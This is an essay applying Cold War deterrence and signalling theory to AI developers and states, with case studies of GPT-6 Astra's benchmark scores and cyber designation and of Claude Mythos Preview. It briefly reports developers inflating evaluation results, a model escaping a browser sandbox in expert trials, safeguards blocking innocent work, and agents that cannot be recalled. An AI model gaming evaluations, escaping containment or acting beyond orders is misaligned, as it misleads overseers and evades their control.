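# Signalling and deterrence among AI developers and states competing on capabilities

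## Who is competing, and what deterrence and signalling mean

Deterrence is the attempt to stop someone from acting by convincing them that the act will not benefit them. Signalling is anything a party does to change what others believe about its abilities or intentions. Strategists developed most of the theory of both during the Cold War, with nuclear weapons in mind, and researchers now apply it to the companies and states competing in artificial intelligence.

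Suppose a company announces an AI model that finds software flaws better than almost any human. A bank would pay for it to repair its own systems, and an intelligence service could use it to break into someone else's. A foreign government reading the announcement must decide whether the model is a commercial product, a weapon or an exaggerated claim. The American company Anthropic put governments in roughly this position in 2026 with its model Claude Mythos Preview.

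The announcement alone does not settle the matter, because the company would say much the same thing in each case.

### Developers, their hosts and their rivals

A developer is a company or laboratory, such as OpenAI or Anthropic in the United States or DeepSeek in China, that trains advanced AI models. Its host government can regulate it, buy from it and restrict what it sells abroad. Rival governments lack that authority, but they can shut the developer out of their own markets, spy on it or attack its computers.

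Even a host government may not know what its own developers have built. *AI and International Security* (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026), an OpenAI paper that draws on interviews with senior national-security figures, argues that governments need better information from AI laboratories, much as Cold War strategists needed technical help from nuclear scientists. OpenAI has an interest in governments relying on it, but the interviewees also describe this lack of information. Jack Shanahan, a retired US Air Force lieutenant general, spoke of decision-makers torn between the claim that AI will end the human race and the claim that it cannot add four-digit numbers.

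Competition between developers is mostly ordinary business. A developer can hurt a competitor by releasing a better model, hiring away its researchers, or using distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of another, with or without the owner's permission. The injured firm can sue or close the offender's account. The vocabulary of deterrence fits this relationship only loosely, because the injured firm cannot lawfully use force and, if both firms are under the same government, a court has authority over them.

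It fits best between states, which have no such court and can do each other great harm. The new element in AI is that states compete largely through companies they do not fully control.

A state can ban a foreign developer's products or break into its servers, and the developer can do little in return except hope that its home government will retaliate on its behalf. It is unclear whether that government would. The economist Thomas Schelling wrote in *The Art of Commitment*, a chapter of his 1966 book *Arms and Influence*, that nobody doubts that American troops would defend California, but that he had heard Frenchmen doubt that those troops would defend France. A private data centre on home soil seems to fall between these cases. It lies inside the border, but a government may well decide that a company's stolen model is not worth a confrontation with another power.

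Erica Lonergan (2025) notes in *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence* that a state may need to deter a firm rather than a government, and that firms can have interests quite different from those of the states around them. A threat to cut off a country's trade, for example, might alarm its finance ministry but not a well-funded laboratory.

### Deterrence by punishment and by denial

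Freedman, in *Introduction—The Evolution of Deterrence Strategy and Research*, defines deterrence as A persuading B not to take a specified step by convincing B that the likely costs exceed the expected gains. The idea came from the study of crime. The utilitarian philosopher Jeremy Bentham supposed that criminals weigh what they might gain against the penalty, so a sufficient penalty would deter them.

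Threatening a penalty is only one way to deter an act, however. Freedman credits the political scientist Glenn Snyder, in *Deterrence and Defense* (1961), with distinguishing two forms of deterrence. Deterrence by punishment threatens to impose costs after an act, as the law does when it threatens burglars with prison. Deterrence by denial discourages an act by making it unlikely to succeed, as a good lock does. A government that fears a rival will use an AI model to attack its power grid can use punishment, by threatening sanctions or a counter-attack, or denial, by finding and repairing flaws in the grid's software before the rival can exploit them.

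Schaub (2009) analyses deterrence by denial and by punishment with the same comparison. The target weighs the expected value of defying the threat against that of complying. An expected value is the sum of each possible outcome's worth multiplied by its probability. Deterrence succeeds if defiance has the lower expected value. A threat of denial reduces what the target would gain from defiance, and a threat of punishment increases what it would lose, so the choice between them depends on how far each can lower the expected value of defiance.

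The two forms also depend on the target believing different things. *What Deters and Why*, a study by the American research institute RAND, reports that some classic theorists thought denial was more persuasive, because an attacker can see a defence but has to guess whether its victim would retaliate. The study also notes that pure denial may be impossible to distinguish from ordinary defence. This is not a problem in practice, because a defence can stop attackers who had not noticed it beforehand.

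Deterrence is easily confused with "compellence", a word Schelling coined for a threat meant to make somebody do something rather than keep them from starting. If I park my car across your path, you must decide whether to crash into it. If you are parked in my path and I threaten to ram you unless you move, I must decide whether to crash, and you may reasonably doubt that I will. A threat meant to compel also needs a deadline and some account of how much will satisfy the person making it, while a threat meant to deter needs neither. Developers are already training stronger AI models, so a government that demands a halt is trying to compel them, even if it calls this deterrence, and compelling them is harder than deterring them.

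Lonergan makes a related distinction between deterring the development of a capability and deterring its use. She thinks deterring development is very difficult, because a state would have to forbid something that nobody can yet describe, and a rival that expects an enormous advantage from a technology may accept almost any consequence to get it. She finds threats against particular uses in particular circumstances more promising. Great powers have struggled to deter malicious hacking in general, she notes, but have done better at deterring specific attacks. If AI follows that pattern, it will contradict theorists' usual view that a standing threat against aggression in general is easier to maintain than a threat that must stop an imminent attack. Lonergan offers this as a plausible proposition for others to test, and the analogy with hacking should not carry too much weight.

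Freedman explains why evidence on deterrence is hard to find. If A threatens B and B does nothing, the threat may have held B back, or B may never have intended to act. A government that threatens a rival over its AI systems and then sees no attack has therefore learned little about whether its threat worked.

### When a threat works

Schelling's chapter yields three conditions for a working threat: the threatener communicates it, the target believes it, and compliance brings safety.

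Even a simple warning may not be understood. Schelling recalls the Western diplomats who warned Mohammad Mossadegh, Iran's prime minister in the early 1950s, that he risked ruin in his dispute with the Anglo-Iranian Oil Company. They apparently could not tell whether he understood them. With AI, the problem is more likely to be the message itself. "Do not build a dangerous model" is too vague for a developer to know which act would violate it. A usable threat would have to specify an event that both sides can observe, and Lonergan doubts that a state could define reliable signs that a rival is nearing some decisive level of capability.

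Serious threats are hard to believe because carrying one out usually hurts whoever made it. The target knows this, and also knows that people who make sincere threats can reconsider when the time comes to act. Schelling's best-known remedy is to remove one's own option of backing down. An army that burns the bridge behind it can't retreat, so its enemy has to expect it to fight.

Governments most readily forget that deterrence requires the target to believe it will be safe if it complies. "One more step and I shoot" deters only if the listener also understands that he will not be shot if he stops. Schelling recalls that a vague warning that he would become angry had some effect on one of his children, until another child pointed out that he was already angry and the threat stopped working. Between states, this failure is more dangerous, because a government that expects an attack whatever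 it does has a reason to strike early. Similarly, a state convinced that its rivals will sabotage its AI projects or cut off its chip supply regardless of its conduct gains nothing by holding back and may as well speed up.

Lonergan's summary of Schelling also requires the threatener to know what the target values, and many real threats have failed on this point. According to *What Deters and Why*, the main theme of some three decades of scholarship has been that the effect of a deterrent message depends on how its receiver interprets it. Japan, for example, went to war in 1941 despite powerful evidence that it would lose. The study also warns that measures meant to deter can frighten a rival into the conflict they were supposed to prevent. Such a measure is then a provocation, an act that a rival takes as a threat or an injury, whether or not anybody meant it as one.

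### Capability and intent, cheap talk and costly signals

Capability is what an actor could do, and intent is what it plans to do. A neighbour with a long ladder could climb in at your bedroom window, but this won't worry you if you are sure he only wants to clean his gutters. Schelling argues that deterrence cannot follow the traditional military practice of focusing on an enemy's capabilities and setting aside its intentions, because the purpose of deterrence is to influence those intentions. He adds that the hardest part is conveying one's own intentions convincingly.

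Even when a declaration is true, Schelling writes, "saying so does not always make it believed". Game theorists call such a declaration cheap talk, meaning a statement that the speaker loses nothing by making, so a liar could make it just as easily. A used-car seller who says the engine is sound is using cheap talk, whether or not he is honest. If he offers to pay for all repairs over the next two years, he sends a costly signal, an act that is believable because a different kind of sender would lose too much by imitating it. The owner of a bad car could make the same offer, but the repair bills would ruin him.

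A signal is credible because it would cost a dishonest sender more than an honest one, not because it is expensive. A developer may spend a fortune on a launch event to persuade its rivals that it has made a breakthrough, but the event is poor evidence because a developer with nothing to show could hire the same hall at the same price. A proof of a theorem that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades is much better evidence, provided the developer's model really produced it, because a firm with a weak model could not buy one at any ordinary price.

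Proving what a model can do does not show how its developer intends to use it, so intent needs separate signals. Any developer could promise never to sell its model to an army, including one that plans to do so. A contract under which the developer forfeits a large sum if it makes such a sale is a more credible signal, because a firm planning the sale would hesitate to sign it. The company in the opening example could prove beyond doubt that its model finds software flaws, but the foreign government would learn nothing from that about what the company intended to do with it.

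### How AI differs from missiles and warships

Cold War theory assumed that governments owned the weapons and that the other side could roughly count them. Lonergan, following the political scientist Michael Horowitz, sees AI as more like electricity, a general-purpose technology that becomes part of many other things. She does not conclude that AI must weaken deterrence. Better intelligence analysis could help states avoid the misreadings that have led to many dangerous crises. But AI differs from older weapons in four ways, each of which makes signals harder to send or interpret.

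Private firms build advanced AI, so a government that wants to know what a rival state intends must also work out what that state's AI companies intend and whether the state could stop them.

The same AI model can be used for both commerce and attack, so strong sales to banks and hospitals do not show that it is harmless. A warship has no comparable civilian use that could explain why it was built.

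Nobody can measure an AI system's strength from satellite photographs, which show the data centre but not what the models inside it can do. Even the owner may be unsure, because, as Pruet and colleagues note, a model that fails at a task after brief reasoning may succeed with more computing power to reason.

Finally, AI agents, programs that carry out a series of steps towards a goal, can act without orders, so an intrusion may reveal nothing about what their owner wanted. In Lonergan's analysis, delegating to agents also undermines Schelling's condition of safety, because a rival that is ready to comply cannot be sure anyone can call the agents back.

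## What a capability demonstration tells a rival

A capability demonstration is a public act that shows what a system can do, such as a release, a test result or a published achievement. A rival government that sees one must judge the sender's strength and purpose separately, and simple arithmetic shows how much the demonstration can change each judgment.

### How an observer updates its beliefs

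Bayes' rule is the standard formula for revising a belief when new evidence arrives. The observer begins with a prior, the probability it gave to a claim before the evidence, and ends with a posterior, the probability it should give afterwards. For a claim H and evidence E, with P(H | E) meaning the probability of H given E, the rule is:

P(H | E) = P(E | H) × P(H) ÷ [P(E | H) × P(H) + P(E | not H) × P(not H)]

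The numbers in the examples below are invented for illustration. Suppose a government thinks there is a 0.3 chance that a foreign developer has a strong model. Developers with strong models give a convincing demonstration with probability 0.9, and those with weak models do so with probability 0.1. Out of 1,000 such developers, 300 would have strong models, and 270 of those would give a convincing demonstration. So would 70 of the 700 with weak models, for a total of 340. A government that sees a convincing demonstration should therefore raise its estimate that the developer has a strong model from 0.3 to 270 ÷ 340, or about 0.79.

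Suppose weak developers learn to fake the demonstration and succeed with probability 0.6. They then give 420 convincing demonstrations instead of 70, and the posterior falls to 270 ÷ 690, or 0.39. That is only slightly above the government's prior of 0.3, even though strong developers behave exactly as before. The size of the government's update depends on how much more likely a strong developer is than a weak one to give a convincing demonstration, and that ratio has dropped from 9 to 1.5.

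With the original numbers, a second, independent successful demonstration would raise the posterior from 0.79 to 0.97. But it would add nothing if whatever trick let a weak developer pass the first test would also get it through the second.

The same rule applies to intent. Suppose the prior probability that a sender is hostile is 0.2, and that hostile senders demonstrate a capability with probability 0.6 and benign ones with probability 0.5. Among 1,000 senders, 120 of the 200 hostile ones and 400 of the 800 benign ones give a demonstration. The posterior probability that a sender who gives one is hostile is therefore 120 ÷ 520, or about 0.23. Benign developers demonstrate their models to attract customers, which makes them nearly as likely to give a demonstration as hostile ones.

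Even the direction of this small change depends on how often the observer assumes hostile senders demonstrate. If they prefer to keep quiet, and so demonstrate with a probability of only 0.3, the same demonstration lowers the probability of hostility to 0.13. On the original figures, a government with a prior of 0.7 would end at 0.74, so the demonstration barely changes the view of either a trusting government or a suspicious one.

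### Signals and indices

The political scientist Robert Jervis distinguished signals from indices in *The Logic of Images in International Relations* (1970). A signal is a statement or act whose meaning depends on a shared understanding between sender and receiver. A diplomatic note is a signal and, like other cheap talk, carries no evidence of its own truth. An index is a statement or act that the observer believes is tied so closely to the sender's real capabilities or intentions that a sender without them could hardly produce it. Costly signals are deliberate, like Jervis's signals, and have some of the evidential force of his indices.

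An index depends on what the observer believes, so a sender that knows what its rivals treat as an index has a reason to manufacture it. Holmes (2020), in *Article Review 145*, recalls an example from the strategist Edward Luttwak. Soviet designers crowded missiles, guns and antennae onto the upper decks of their warships, in plain view, while American designers put missiles in silos inside the hull. The American technology was far better, but the Soviet ships looked more formidable. Visible missiles were therefore a poor index, and an observer who counted them would have overrated the Soviet navy.

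A chief executive's claim to lead the field in AI is a signal, while a mathematical proof is much closer to an index. OpenAI published two results on the gaps between prime numbers in *GPT-6 Astra*, the post that launched its flagship model on 3 September 2026. For more than a decade, the best known result had been that infinitely many pairs of primes lie at most 246 apart. The mathematician Julia Stadlmann had recently reduced this to 240, and OpenAI says that Astra helped to bring it down to 186. A number theorist in Beijing can check such a proof without access to the model or any trust in the company, but she can't check how many other problems the model failed on or how much of the work people did.

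Test scores lie somewhere in between, and they have been getting less reliable. A benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a score, is a fair index as long as only a capable model can do well on it. Fortune (2025) reported in January that OpenAI had funded the development of FrontierMath, a set of unpublished mathematics problems. OpenAI's o3 model had scored just over 25% on it in a December 2024 demonstration, when other leading models scored under 2%. OpenAI had apparently told Epoch AI, which compiled the problems, to keep the funding secret until the day of the demonstration. This does not show that the score was false, but outsiders could not run o3 themselves because it was not yet on sale, and until that day they could not know who had paid for the test.

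Results from unreleased models often have this weakness, because the developer chooses the test, the settings and the timing, and nobody else can repeat the exercise. In terms of the first example, the observer should put the weak sender's chance of producing a good demonstration nearer 0.6 than 0.1, unless outsiders can verify the result from the output alone.

### When a capability is worth revealing

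Unlike the senders discussed so far, military planners often want to hide a capability, because some capabilities stop working once the enemy knows about them. A new tank still works after the enemy has read about it, but a secret way of disabling the enemy's missiles through a software flaw is useless once the enemy repairs the flaw. Green and Long (2017) describe the resulting dilemma in *Invisible Doomsday Machines*. A state can't deter a rival with a capability it keeps hidden. If it claims to have the capability without proving it, the rival will suspect a bluff, and if it proves the claim, the rival learns what to fix.

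In *Conceal or Reveal?* (2020), the political scientists Brendan Rittenhouse Green and Austin Long conclude that states are more likely to reveal a capability when it is less unique, meaning that they have other ways of doing the same job. States are also more likely to reveal a capability when they doubt that the adversary can counter it.

Their 2017 essay gives a case at each extreme. According to East German intelligence sources, the United States developed a programme called CANOPY WING in the early 1980s to interfere with Soviet military command. Washington kept it secret because it had no substitute and the Soviets could have repaired the weakness fairly easily. In 1983, by contrast, the Reagan administration caught Moscow lying by releasing its intercepts of Soviet air-defence radio after a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner. The release sacrificed little intelligence because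 the intercepts were useful but hardly unique, and changing the whole communications system would have been slow and expensive for the Soviets.

The main historical evidence comes from the tracking of Soviet missile submarines, which Long described on the podcast of International Security (2021). In the 1960s the Americans kept this ability secret because it gave them unique warning of war and they expected that the Soviets could counter it. A spy ring led by John Walker revealed it to the Soviets, who then built longer-range missiles and kept their submarines near home, where they could protect them. By the 1980s the Americans had recovered much of the ability and believed that the Soviets would have great trouble building quieter submarines. Admirals now discussed it openly before Congress. A former official told Long and a fellow researcher that the aim was to show the Soviets a mountain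 too high to climb. This is a single case, chosen by the researchers, but it is useful because the Americans first hid and later displayed the same capability as they came to expect that countering it would be harder.

Researchers disagree about when to reveal a capability. Long thinks disclosure does most good in long peacetime competition, because a rival who backs down in a crisis can repair the flaw and return two years later. Jensen (2024), in *Competition in the Shadow of Technology*, uses a mathematical model of crisis bargaining and finds more use for disclosure during crises. A state might reveal a weapon instead of applying direct military pressure, to restrain a rival inclined to gamble, or to make up for a poor performance in another war. Each display works by changing the rival's estimate of its chances in a fight. The rival must therefore believe the display, but a state about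 to lose a confrontation has a strong incentive to exaggerate. Thomas Mahnken, in a report for CSBA, a Washington defence institute, adds that even without a crisis, a state has a motive to disclose because doing so can lead a rival to spend money on countermeasures.

Green and Long's test gives different results for different parts of an AI system. An exploit, code that takes advantage of a software flaw, is the standard example of a capability to hide. Once the software's owner knows about the flaw, they can release a fix within days, and the exploit no longer works, so a government with only one way into a rival's power grid would be foolish to reveal it.

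A model's general ability to find such flaws is much safer to reveal. The rival already knew it had weaknesses, and it doesn't learn where they are. To protect itself fully, it would have to search all of its software and repair what it finds, which is slow even with a good model of its own. A developer can therefore publish a success rate and keep the exploits secret. Holmes recommends this approach for weapons generally, showing what the force can do while withholding the technical details. The Americans seem to have done something similar with stealth aircraft in the 1980s, letting the Soviets see that stealth worked while feeding them false information about how it worked.

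Training methods pose a different danger, because a rival that learns how a developer produced a result may copy the method rather than repair a weakness. Even a bare announcement reveals that the result is possible, so the rival no longer has to wonder whether the research is worth funding. Green and Long's test is less useful here because it was designed for capabilities that exploit an enemy's weakness.

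Concealment also affects what a rival should infer from silence. In the first example, strong developers nearly always demonstrate, so a developer that demonstrates nothing has only a 0.05 chance of being strong. If most strong developers instead keep their best work secret and demonstrate with probability 0.3, a silent developer has a 0.25 chance of being strong, barely below the prior. A government should use figures like the second set when watching a secretive military laboratory, and figures like the first when watching a company that needs customers.

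### Several audiences at once

The submarine admirals knew whom they were addressing, but a developer launching a model addresses customers, investors, possible recruits and regulators in the same post, and foreign governments read it too. OpenAI's launch post for Astra contains praise from a law-software company and a trading firm, a price list, the prime-number results, claims that the model behaves well and a notice that it has crossed the company's highest threshold for dangerous hacking ability. A foreign intelligence analyst has to decide which of these statements, if any, were meant for her government.

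Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics*, a Fortune article, notes that high scores help AI companies win customers and sometimes hire engineers, and that OpenAI would like to present itself as having the best models before a possible IPO in 2027. Those motives would produce an impressive launch even if no one at the company had thought about China. They are also why the benign sender's probability of demonstrating is so high (0.5 in the example above).

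In *Cheap Talk with Two Audiences* (1989), the economists Joseph Farrell and Robert Gibbons studied how a second listener affects talk of this kind. A second listener can make a speaker more honest, because a lie that pleases one listener may hurt the speaker with the other. But the second listener can also make it impossible to convey a truth that the first would have believed in private. If a developer publicly boasts to customers that its model can break into computers, it will also alarm regulators, so the boast is somewhat more believable than it would be in a sales meeting. A public warning to regulators is less believable than a private one, because customers hear it too and it looks a little like advertising.

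CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, observes that some signals are unintentional and that companies may judge the costs of signals differently from governments. A firm may see no downside to boasting about hacking, since its lawyers have cleared the claim and its customers like it, while a foreign ministry sees a step that a prudent state would take only after careful thought. Firms closer to the military can make the same mistake. Chapman (2025), in *Are New Defense Companies Giving Away Sensitive Info Through Marketing?*, argues that young defence companies may be telling the public too much and so weakening the deterrence they hope to support. These firms are revealing capabilities without applying Green and Long's test, because the person who decides what to publish is thinking about sales.

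A government also cannot easily correct the impression. It may not know what the company has left out, and a rival will expect it to call the product harmless whether or not it is. Lonergan thinks that opacity and the incentives for secrecy make it especially hard to signal military AI capabilities by displaying them. Commercial AI poses a further problem because companies display it all the time for reasons unrelated to deterrence.

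### Astra's two scores

On the day GPT-6 Astra launched, it scored 62.7% in one set of runs on the ARC-AGI-3 test and 99.9% in another, according to *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* from ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the test. ARC-AGI-3 is a collection of unfamiliar turn-based games without instructions. Players must discover the rules and the goal by trying things, and humans can solve all of the games.

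The runs differed mainly in the harness, the software around a model that determines which tools it can use and what information carries over from one step to the next. ARC Prize's Standard harness gives every developer's model the same minimal interface, and the model keeps only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations, using features that OpenAI designed for its own models. Even with its reasoning effort set to "none", Astra scored 96.7% in the Provider Adapter, well above its best result in the Standard harness. The 99.9% run also cost less, at about $19,000 compared with $26,000.

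OpenAI put its new model's 99.9% score at the top of its launch post and mentioned its harness in a footnote. According to TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, many outlets, including TNW, then compared that score with the 7.8% of OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. That model was tested in the Standard harness, so the fair comparison is between the new model's 62.7% and GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%. A rival that relied on press coverage would have overestimated the improvement, although it was still very large.

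Which score to use depends on the purpose. A government comparing two developers' models needs the same harness for both, so it should use the lower score, 62.7%. If it wants to know what a hostile user could do with Astra, the higher score is the better guide, because a capable user will build or buy the best harness available. TNW notes that the Provider Adapter relies on documented features that any customer can use. It also reports that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, which scored 30.2% in the Standard harness, cleared every level in a harness built by the chip company Nvidia. Its Standard score was therefore far below the limit of what it could do.

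Both figures also measure performance in games, which ARC Prize points out have fixed rules and closed goals, unlike most real tasks. ARC Prize calls Astra's result a step change but says it is "not claiming" that Astra is artificial general intelligence, a system able to learn any skill as efficiently as a human. A foreign defence ministry should conclude from the test that the model learns unfamiliar rules quickly, but the test doesn't show whether it could plan a blockade.

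The published numbers also kept changing for a while. Forlini compared archived copies of the launch post and found that Astra's hallucination rate, a measure of false statements, had gone from 4.2% to 2% and back. The mathematics score of Anthropic's competing Fable 5.1 fell from 87.8% to 78%, then rose to 83%. OpenAI said that most evaluations vary by a few percentage points with the exact version and settings, and that it had made corrections to give its best estimates. Some changes favoured its competitors. Stanford researchers Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy suspected "benchmaxxing", or repeating a test under different conditions to get the best score, while Vincent Sunn Chen of Snorkel AI thought that late changes were normal before a launch.

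For a rival state, revisions to the scores matter less than the harness, because a shift of two points, or even ten, doesn't change the broad picture. Meta's Llama 4 in 2025 should worry it more. Meta denied having boosted the scores with an internal version of the model that the public could not use, but Yann LeCun, its former chief AI scientist, later said the company had "fudged" the results. That would mean a weaker developer had made itself look like a stronger one.

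A developer can do the same less obviously by choosing which results to feature. OpenAI's post opens with tests on which Astra scores close to 100%. Much further down, a table lists Astra at 61.2 on a broad index by the testing firm Artificial Analysis, compared with 60.9 for GPT-5.6 Sol and 65.7 for Fable 5.1. OpenAI did publish this figure, but a reader who stopped after the first page would have a very different idea of the gap between OpenAI and its competitors.

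### Astra's Critical designation

Two days before the launch, OpenAI announced that Astra had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity in its Preparedness Framework, the company's own rules for handling dangerous capabilities. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) explains that a model reaches this level if it can either find unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended real systems and turn them into working exploits without human help, or devise and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets when given only a general goal. No earlier OpenAI model had received the designation. In August the company had said only that it could not rule that level out.

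A rival can learn more from the evidence behind the label than from the label itself. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known flaws into exploits, but OpenAI worried that the model might have seen those flaws in training. It built a new test from 20 serious flaws, all disclosed in the preceding months, in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser. Astra did far better on this test than GPT-5.6 Sol, and it also found and used two unreported flaws. In separate trials with experts, it broke out of a browser's protective sandbox and took full control of a hardened operating system from an ordinary user's account. OpenAI said it was reporting the two new flaws to V8's maintainers, who can confirm that they are real. This gives outsiders an index, so they don't have to rely on OpenAI's word alone.

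The designation also burdens the company. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires safeguards during the development of a Critical model, even if the company never intends to release it. OpenAI says it delayed parts of Astra's development and release, and the version it launched refuses to write demonstration exploits. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) adds that the safeguards may interrupt innocent work, including work unrelated to security. A developer with a mediocre model would gain little by accepting these delays and restrictions. However, OpenAI wrote the rules and judged its own model by them, and being the first to reach a frightening threshold has some publicity value. The designation should make an observer somewhat more confident in Astra's strength, and the verified flaws should increase that confidence further.

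The post reveals very little about OpenAI's purpose. OpenAI says that it wants to help defenders repair their systems and that only a small group of testers will have the advanced abilities at first. A foreign government would notice that the restrictions apply to customers, that OpenAI itself has the unrestricted model because it needs it for testing, and that the post does not name the testers. A company devoted to defence would be about as likely to publish such a post as one that had quietly agreed to help its government's hackers, so, as in the intent example, the post would barely change the foreign government's view.

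### Disclosure in research races

Developers might also publish results to discourage competitors. Economists have studied this possibility for decades, mostly in models of patent races, where firms spend money to reach an invention first. In *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* (1983), Drew Fudenberg, Richard Gilbert and colleagues show that even a small lead can make the follower give up at once if it can see the lead and cannot overtake. If the follower can leap ahead through a discovery of its own, it stays in the race.

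A demonstration of progress may deter a rival, but the rival may also learn from it. David Gill's *Strategic Disclosure of Intermediate Research Results* (2008) weighs these two effects. The leader sometimes discloses a partial result anyway, because it shows commitment to the project and may persuade the rival to drop out. A firm may also disclose because it needs money. *Innovation and Communication* (1983), by Sudipto Bhattacharya and Jay Ritter, models a firm that must reveal some of its knowledge to get good terms from investors, although competitors learn from whatever it reveals. The disclosure is believable because the firm gives up knowledge to make it, and it may have been meant for investors rather than for the competitors who also see it.

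*Truth or Consequences* (2001), by Barry Bayus, Sanjay Jain and Ambar Rao, examined late software products and found evidence consistent with some firms deliberately announcing products before they were ready, to keep competitors out of a market. A rival may suspect the same of a developer that publishes scores from an unreleased AI model, but has much less reason to if the developer presents a verifiable proof or a confirmed software flaw.

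These results carry over to AI only in part. A software firm that sees itself beaten can turn to another product, but OpenAI's large competitors have shown no sign of leaving the field. A government that believes its security is at stake has no such alternative, so the discouragement on which Gill's result depends is likely to be weak between states. Leapfrogging also looks common in AI, since the top scores often pass from one developer to another.

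In James Anton and Dennis Yao's model in *Little Patents and Big Secrets* (2004), firms with weak legal protection for their inventions disclose the small ones freely and guard the largest mainly by secrecy, because an imitator would gain most from those. AI developers have limited legal protection for their training methods. If they behave like the firms in the model, their published methods are a biased sample of what they know, and a government or other rival that judges a developer's research by its papers will tend to underrate it.

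## How rivals read Claude Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, an AI model it had no plans to sell to the general public. Anthropic's announcement, *Project Glasswing* (2026), reported that the model had found thousands of serious software flaws unknown to the software's makers, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Over the next five months Chinese commentators, a competing developer, German officials and China's minister of state security all had to decide how to interpret this. Few of them openly doubted that the model could do roughly what Anthropic claimed, but it was harder to determine why the company was withholding it.

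### What Anthropic showed and what it withheld

Anthropic described three finds in detail. The model discovered a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for security, that let an attacker crash a machine just by connecting to it. It found a 16-year-old flaw in the video software FFmpeg, in a line of code that automatic testing tools had run five million times without catching the flaw. It combined several flaws in Linux, which runs most of the world's servers, to turn an ordinary user's account into full control of the machine. The maintainers had fixed all of these flaws before Anthropic published them, so the details were of little use to attackers.

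For many of the other flaws, the company published only cryptographic hashes. A hash is a short code computed from a document, and nobody can work back from the code to the document. Once Anthropic releases the document, anyone can recompute the hash and confirm that the company had that text in April. This partly solves the dilemma that Green and Long describe, because the company can prove later what it knew without telling attackers now where to look. Until the release, though, the hash is almost no evidence that the company found a flaw, because the hash of any other text would look much the same.

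Anthropic gave the model to the members of Project Glasswing, a programme to find and fix flaws in important software. Eleven outside organisations joined at launch, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the bank JPMorganChase, and more than 40 others that build or maintain critical software also received access. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in free use, after which members would pay. The named partners included no Chinese company.

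Anthropic gave defence as its purpose, but a reader in Beijing would also have noticed that the company listed China, with Iran, North Korea and Russia, among the states behind attacks on infrastructure. Anthropic disclosed that it was discussing the model's offensive and defensive abilities with US officials, and it argued that the United States and its allies must keep a "decisive lead" in AI. None of this shows that anyone planned to use Mythos against China, but it made clear to Chinese readers that the company sided with the United States.

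### The British test

Outsiders could inspect the repaired flaws, but they could not tell how much of the work the model had done alone. The best independent evidence is *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, in which the AI Security Institute, a British government body, reports its own tests.

The institute had built a simulated company network called The Last Ones. Taking it over requires 32 steps, which the institute estimates would take humans 20 hours. Mythos Preview completed the attack in 3 of 10 attempts, and no earlier model had completed it. On average it completed 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6.

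A success rate of 0.3 is more worrying if an attacker can keep trying, because five independent attempts would give about a 0.83 chance (1 − 0.7⁵) of at least one takeover. On a real network, however, the first failure might alert the defenders. The simulation had no defenders, and there was no penalty for setting off alarms. The institute therefore concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once it had a way in, but would not say whether it could attack well-defended ones. The model also failed to finish a second simulation, built around industrial equipment, because it got stuck in the ordinary computer systems.

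A foreign government should have given this test more weight than Anthropic's post because the institute had no model to sell, though a Chinese analyst might discount results from a close American ally. The limits it found did not last long. According to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*, a newer version of Mythos later cleared all of the institute's attack simulations. In February, the institute had estimated that AI cyber capabilities were doubling every 4.7 months. It later found that both Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had substantially exceeded that pace, but it could not tell whether this was a new trend or a single jump.

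### Prudence, commerce or a handicap for China

Chinese technology writers responded within days. *Claude Mythos*, a collection of translated reactions published by the China technology newsletter ChinaTalk, describes the mood as "slightly-grudging esteem". This is surprising because some people in China call Claude "anti-China AI" because of the politics of Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, though programmers there still use it.

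A pseudonymous writer for the technology outlet GeekPark saw the restricted access as prudent. The writer thought Anthropic had to disclose the danger so that defenders would act, but that opening the model to everyone could have set off a catastrophe. The writer added that nobody yet knew whether this judgment was right.

Founder Park, a GeekPark publication for entrepreneurs, was more cynical. It imagined Amodei telling the world that evil nations would soon have the same ability, that Mythos would protect companies sharing Anthropic's values, and that those companies should pay. The writer observed that a company can make money by collecting protection money as well as by selling access. A technology blogger who writes as Cyber Zen Heart thought Anthropic had real safety concerns and was also using them to set a new price band and tighten its control over customers.

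Founder Park also saw a strategic handicap for developers that had fallen behind. If the best models stop being available to the public, those developers can no longer distil them and will struggle even to find out how they solve problems. In its view, Chinese companies that expected to catch up soon were therefore relying on an assumption from a period that was ending. This harm does not depend on Anthropic's motive, because a company that restricted its model purely for safety would deprive its competitors of just as much.

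All three readings rest on the observation that Anthropic described a powerful model and let only selected organisations use it. A cautious company would do that, but so would a greedy one or one that wanted to hold China back, so the restriction is little evidence of which motive Anthropic had. The $100 million in free use is slight evidence against the protection-money reading, but many businesses give away samples to attract paying customers.

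Some in the Chinese security industry already saw a commercial opportunity in Mythos. On 17 April the trade newspaper 中国电子报 (2026) reported that insiders were calling Mythos a "nuclear"-grade model for networks. The newspaper expected it to hurt traditional security businesses at first and then to benefit Chinese firms that had their own security models.

Chinese officials may have been focused on other matters. On 15 April Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, published a long essay in the Communist Party's main theoretical journal. Trivium China's *China's spy chief lays out threat landscape* (2026) lists six categories of threat from the essay, including espionage, separatism and the technology contest between great powers, but AI has no category of its own. Chen had probably finished most of the essay before Anthropic's announcement, so it is weak evidence of how he first reacted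 to it.

### OpenAI's answer and a German warning

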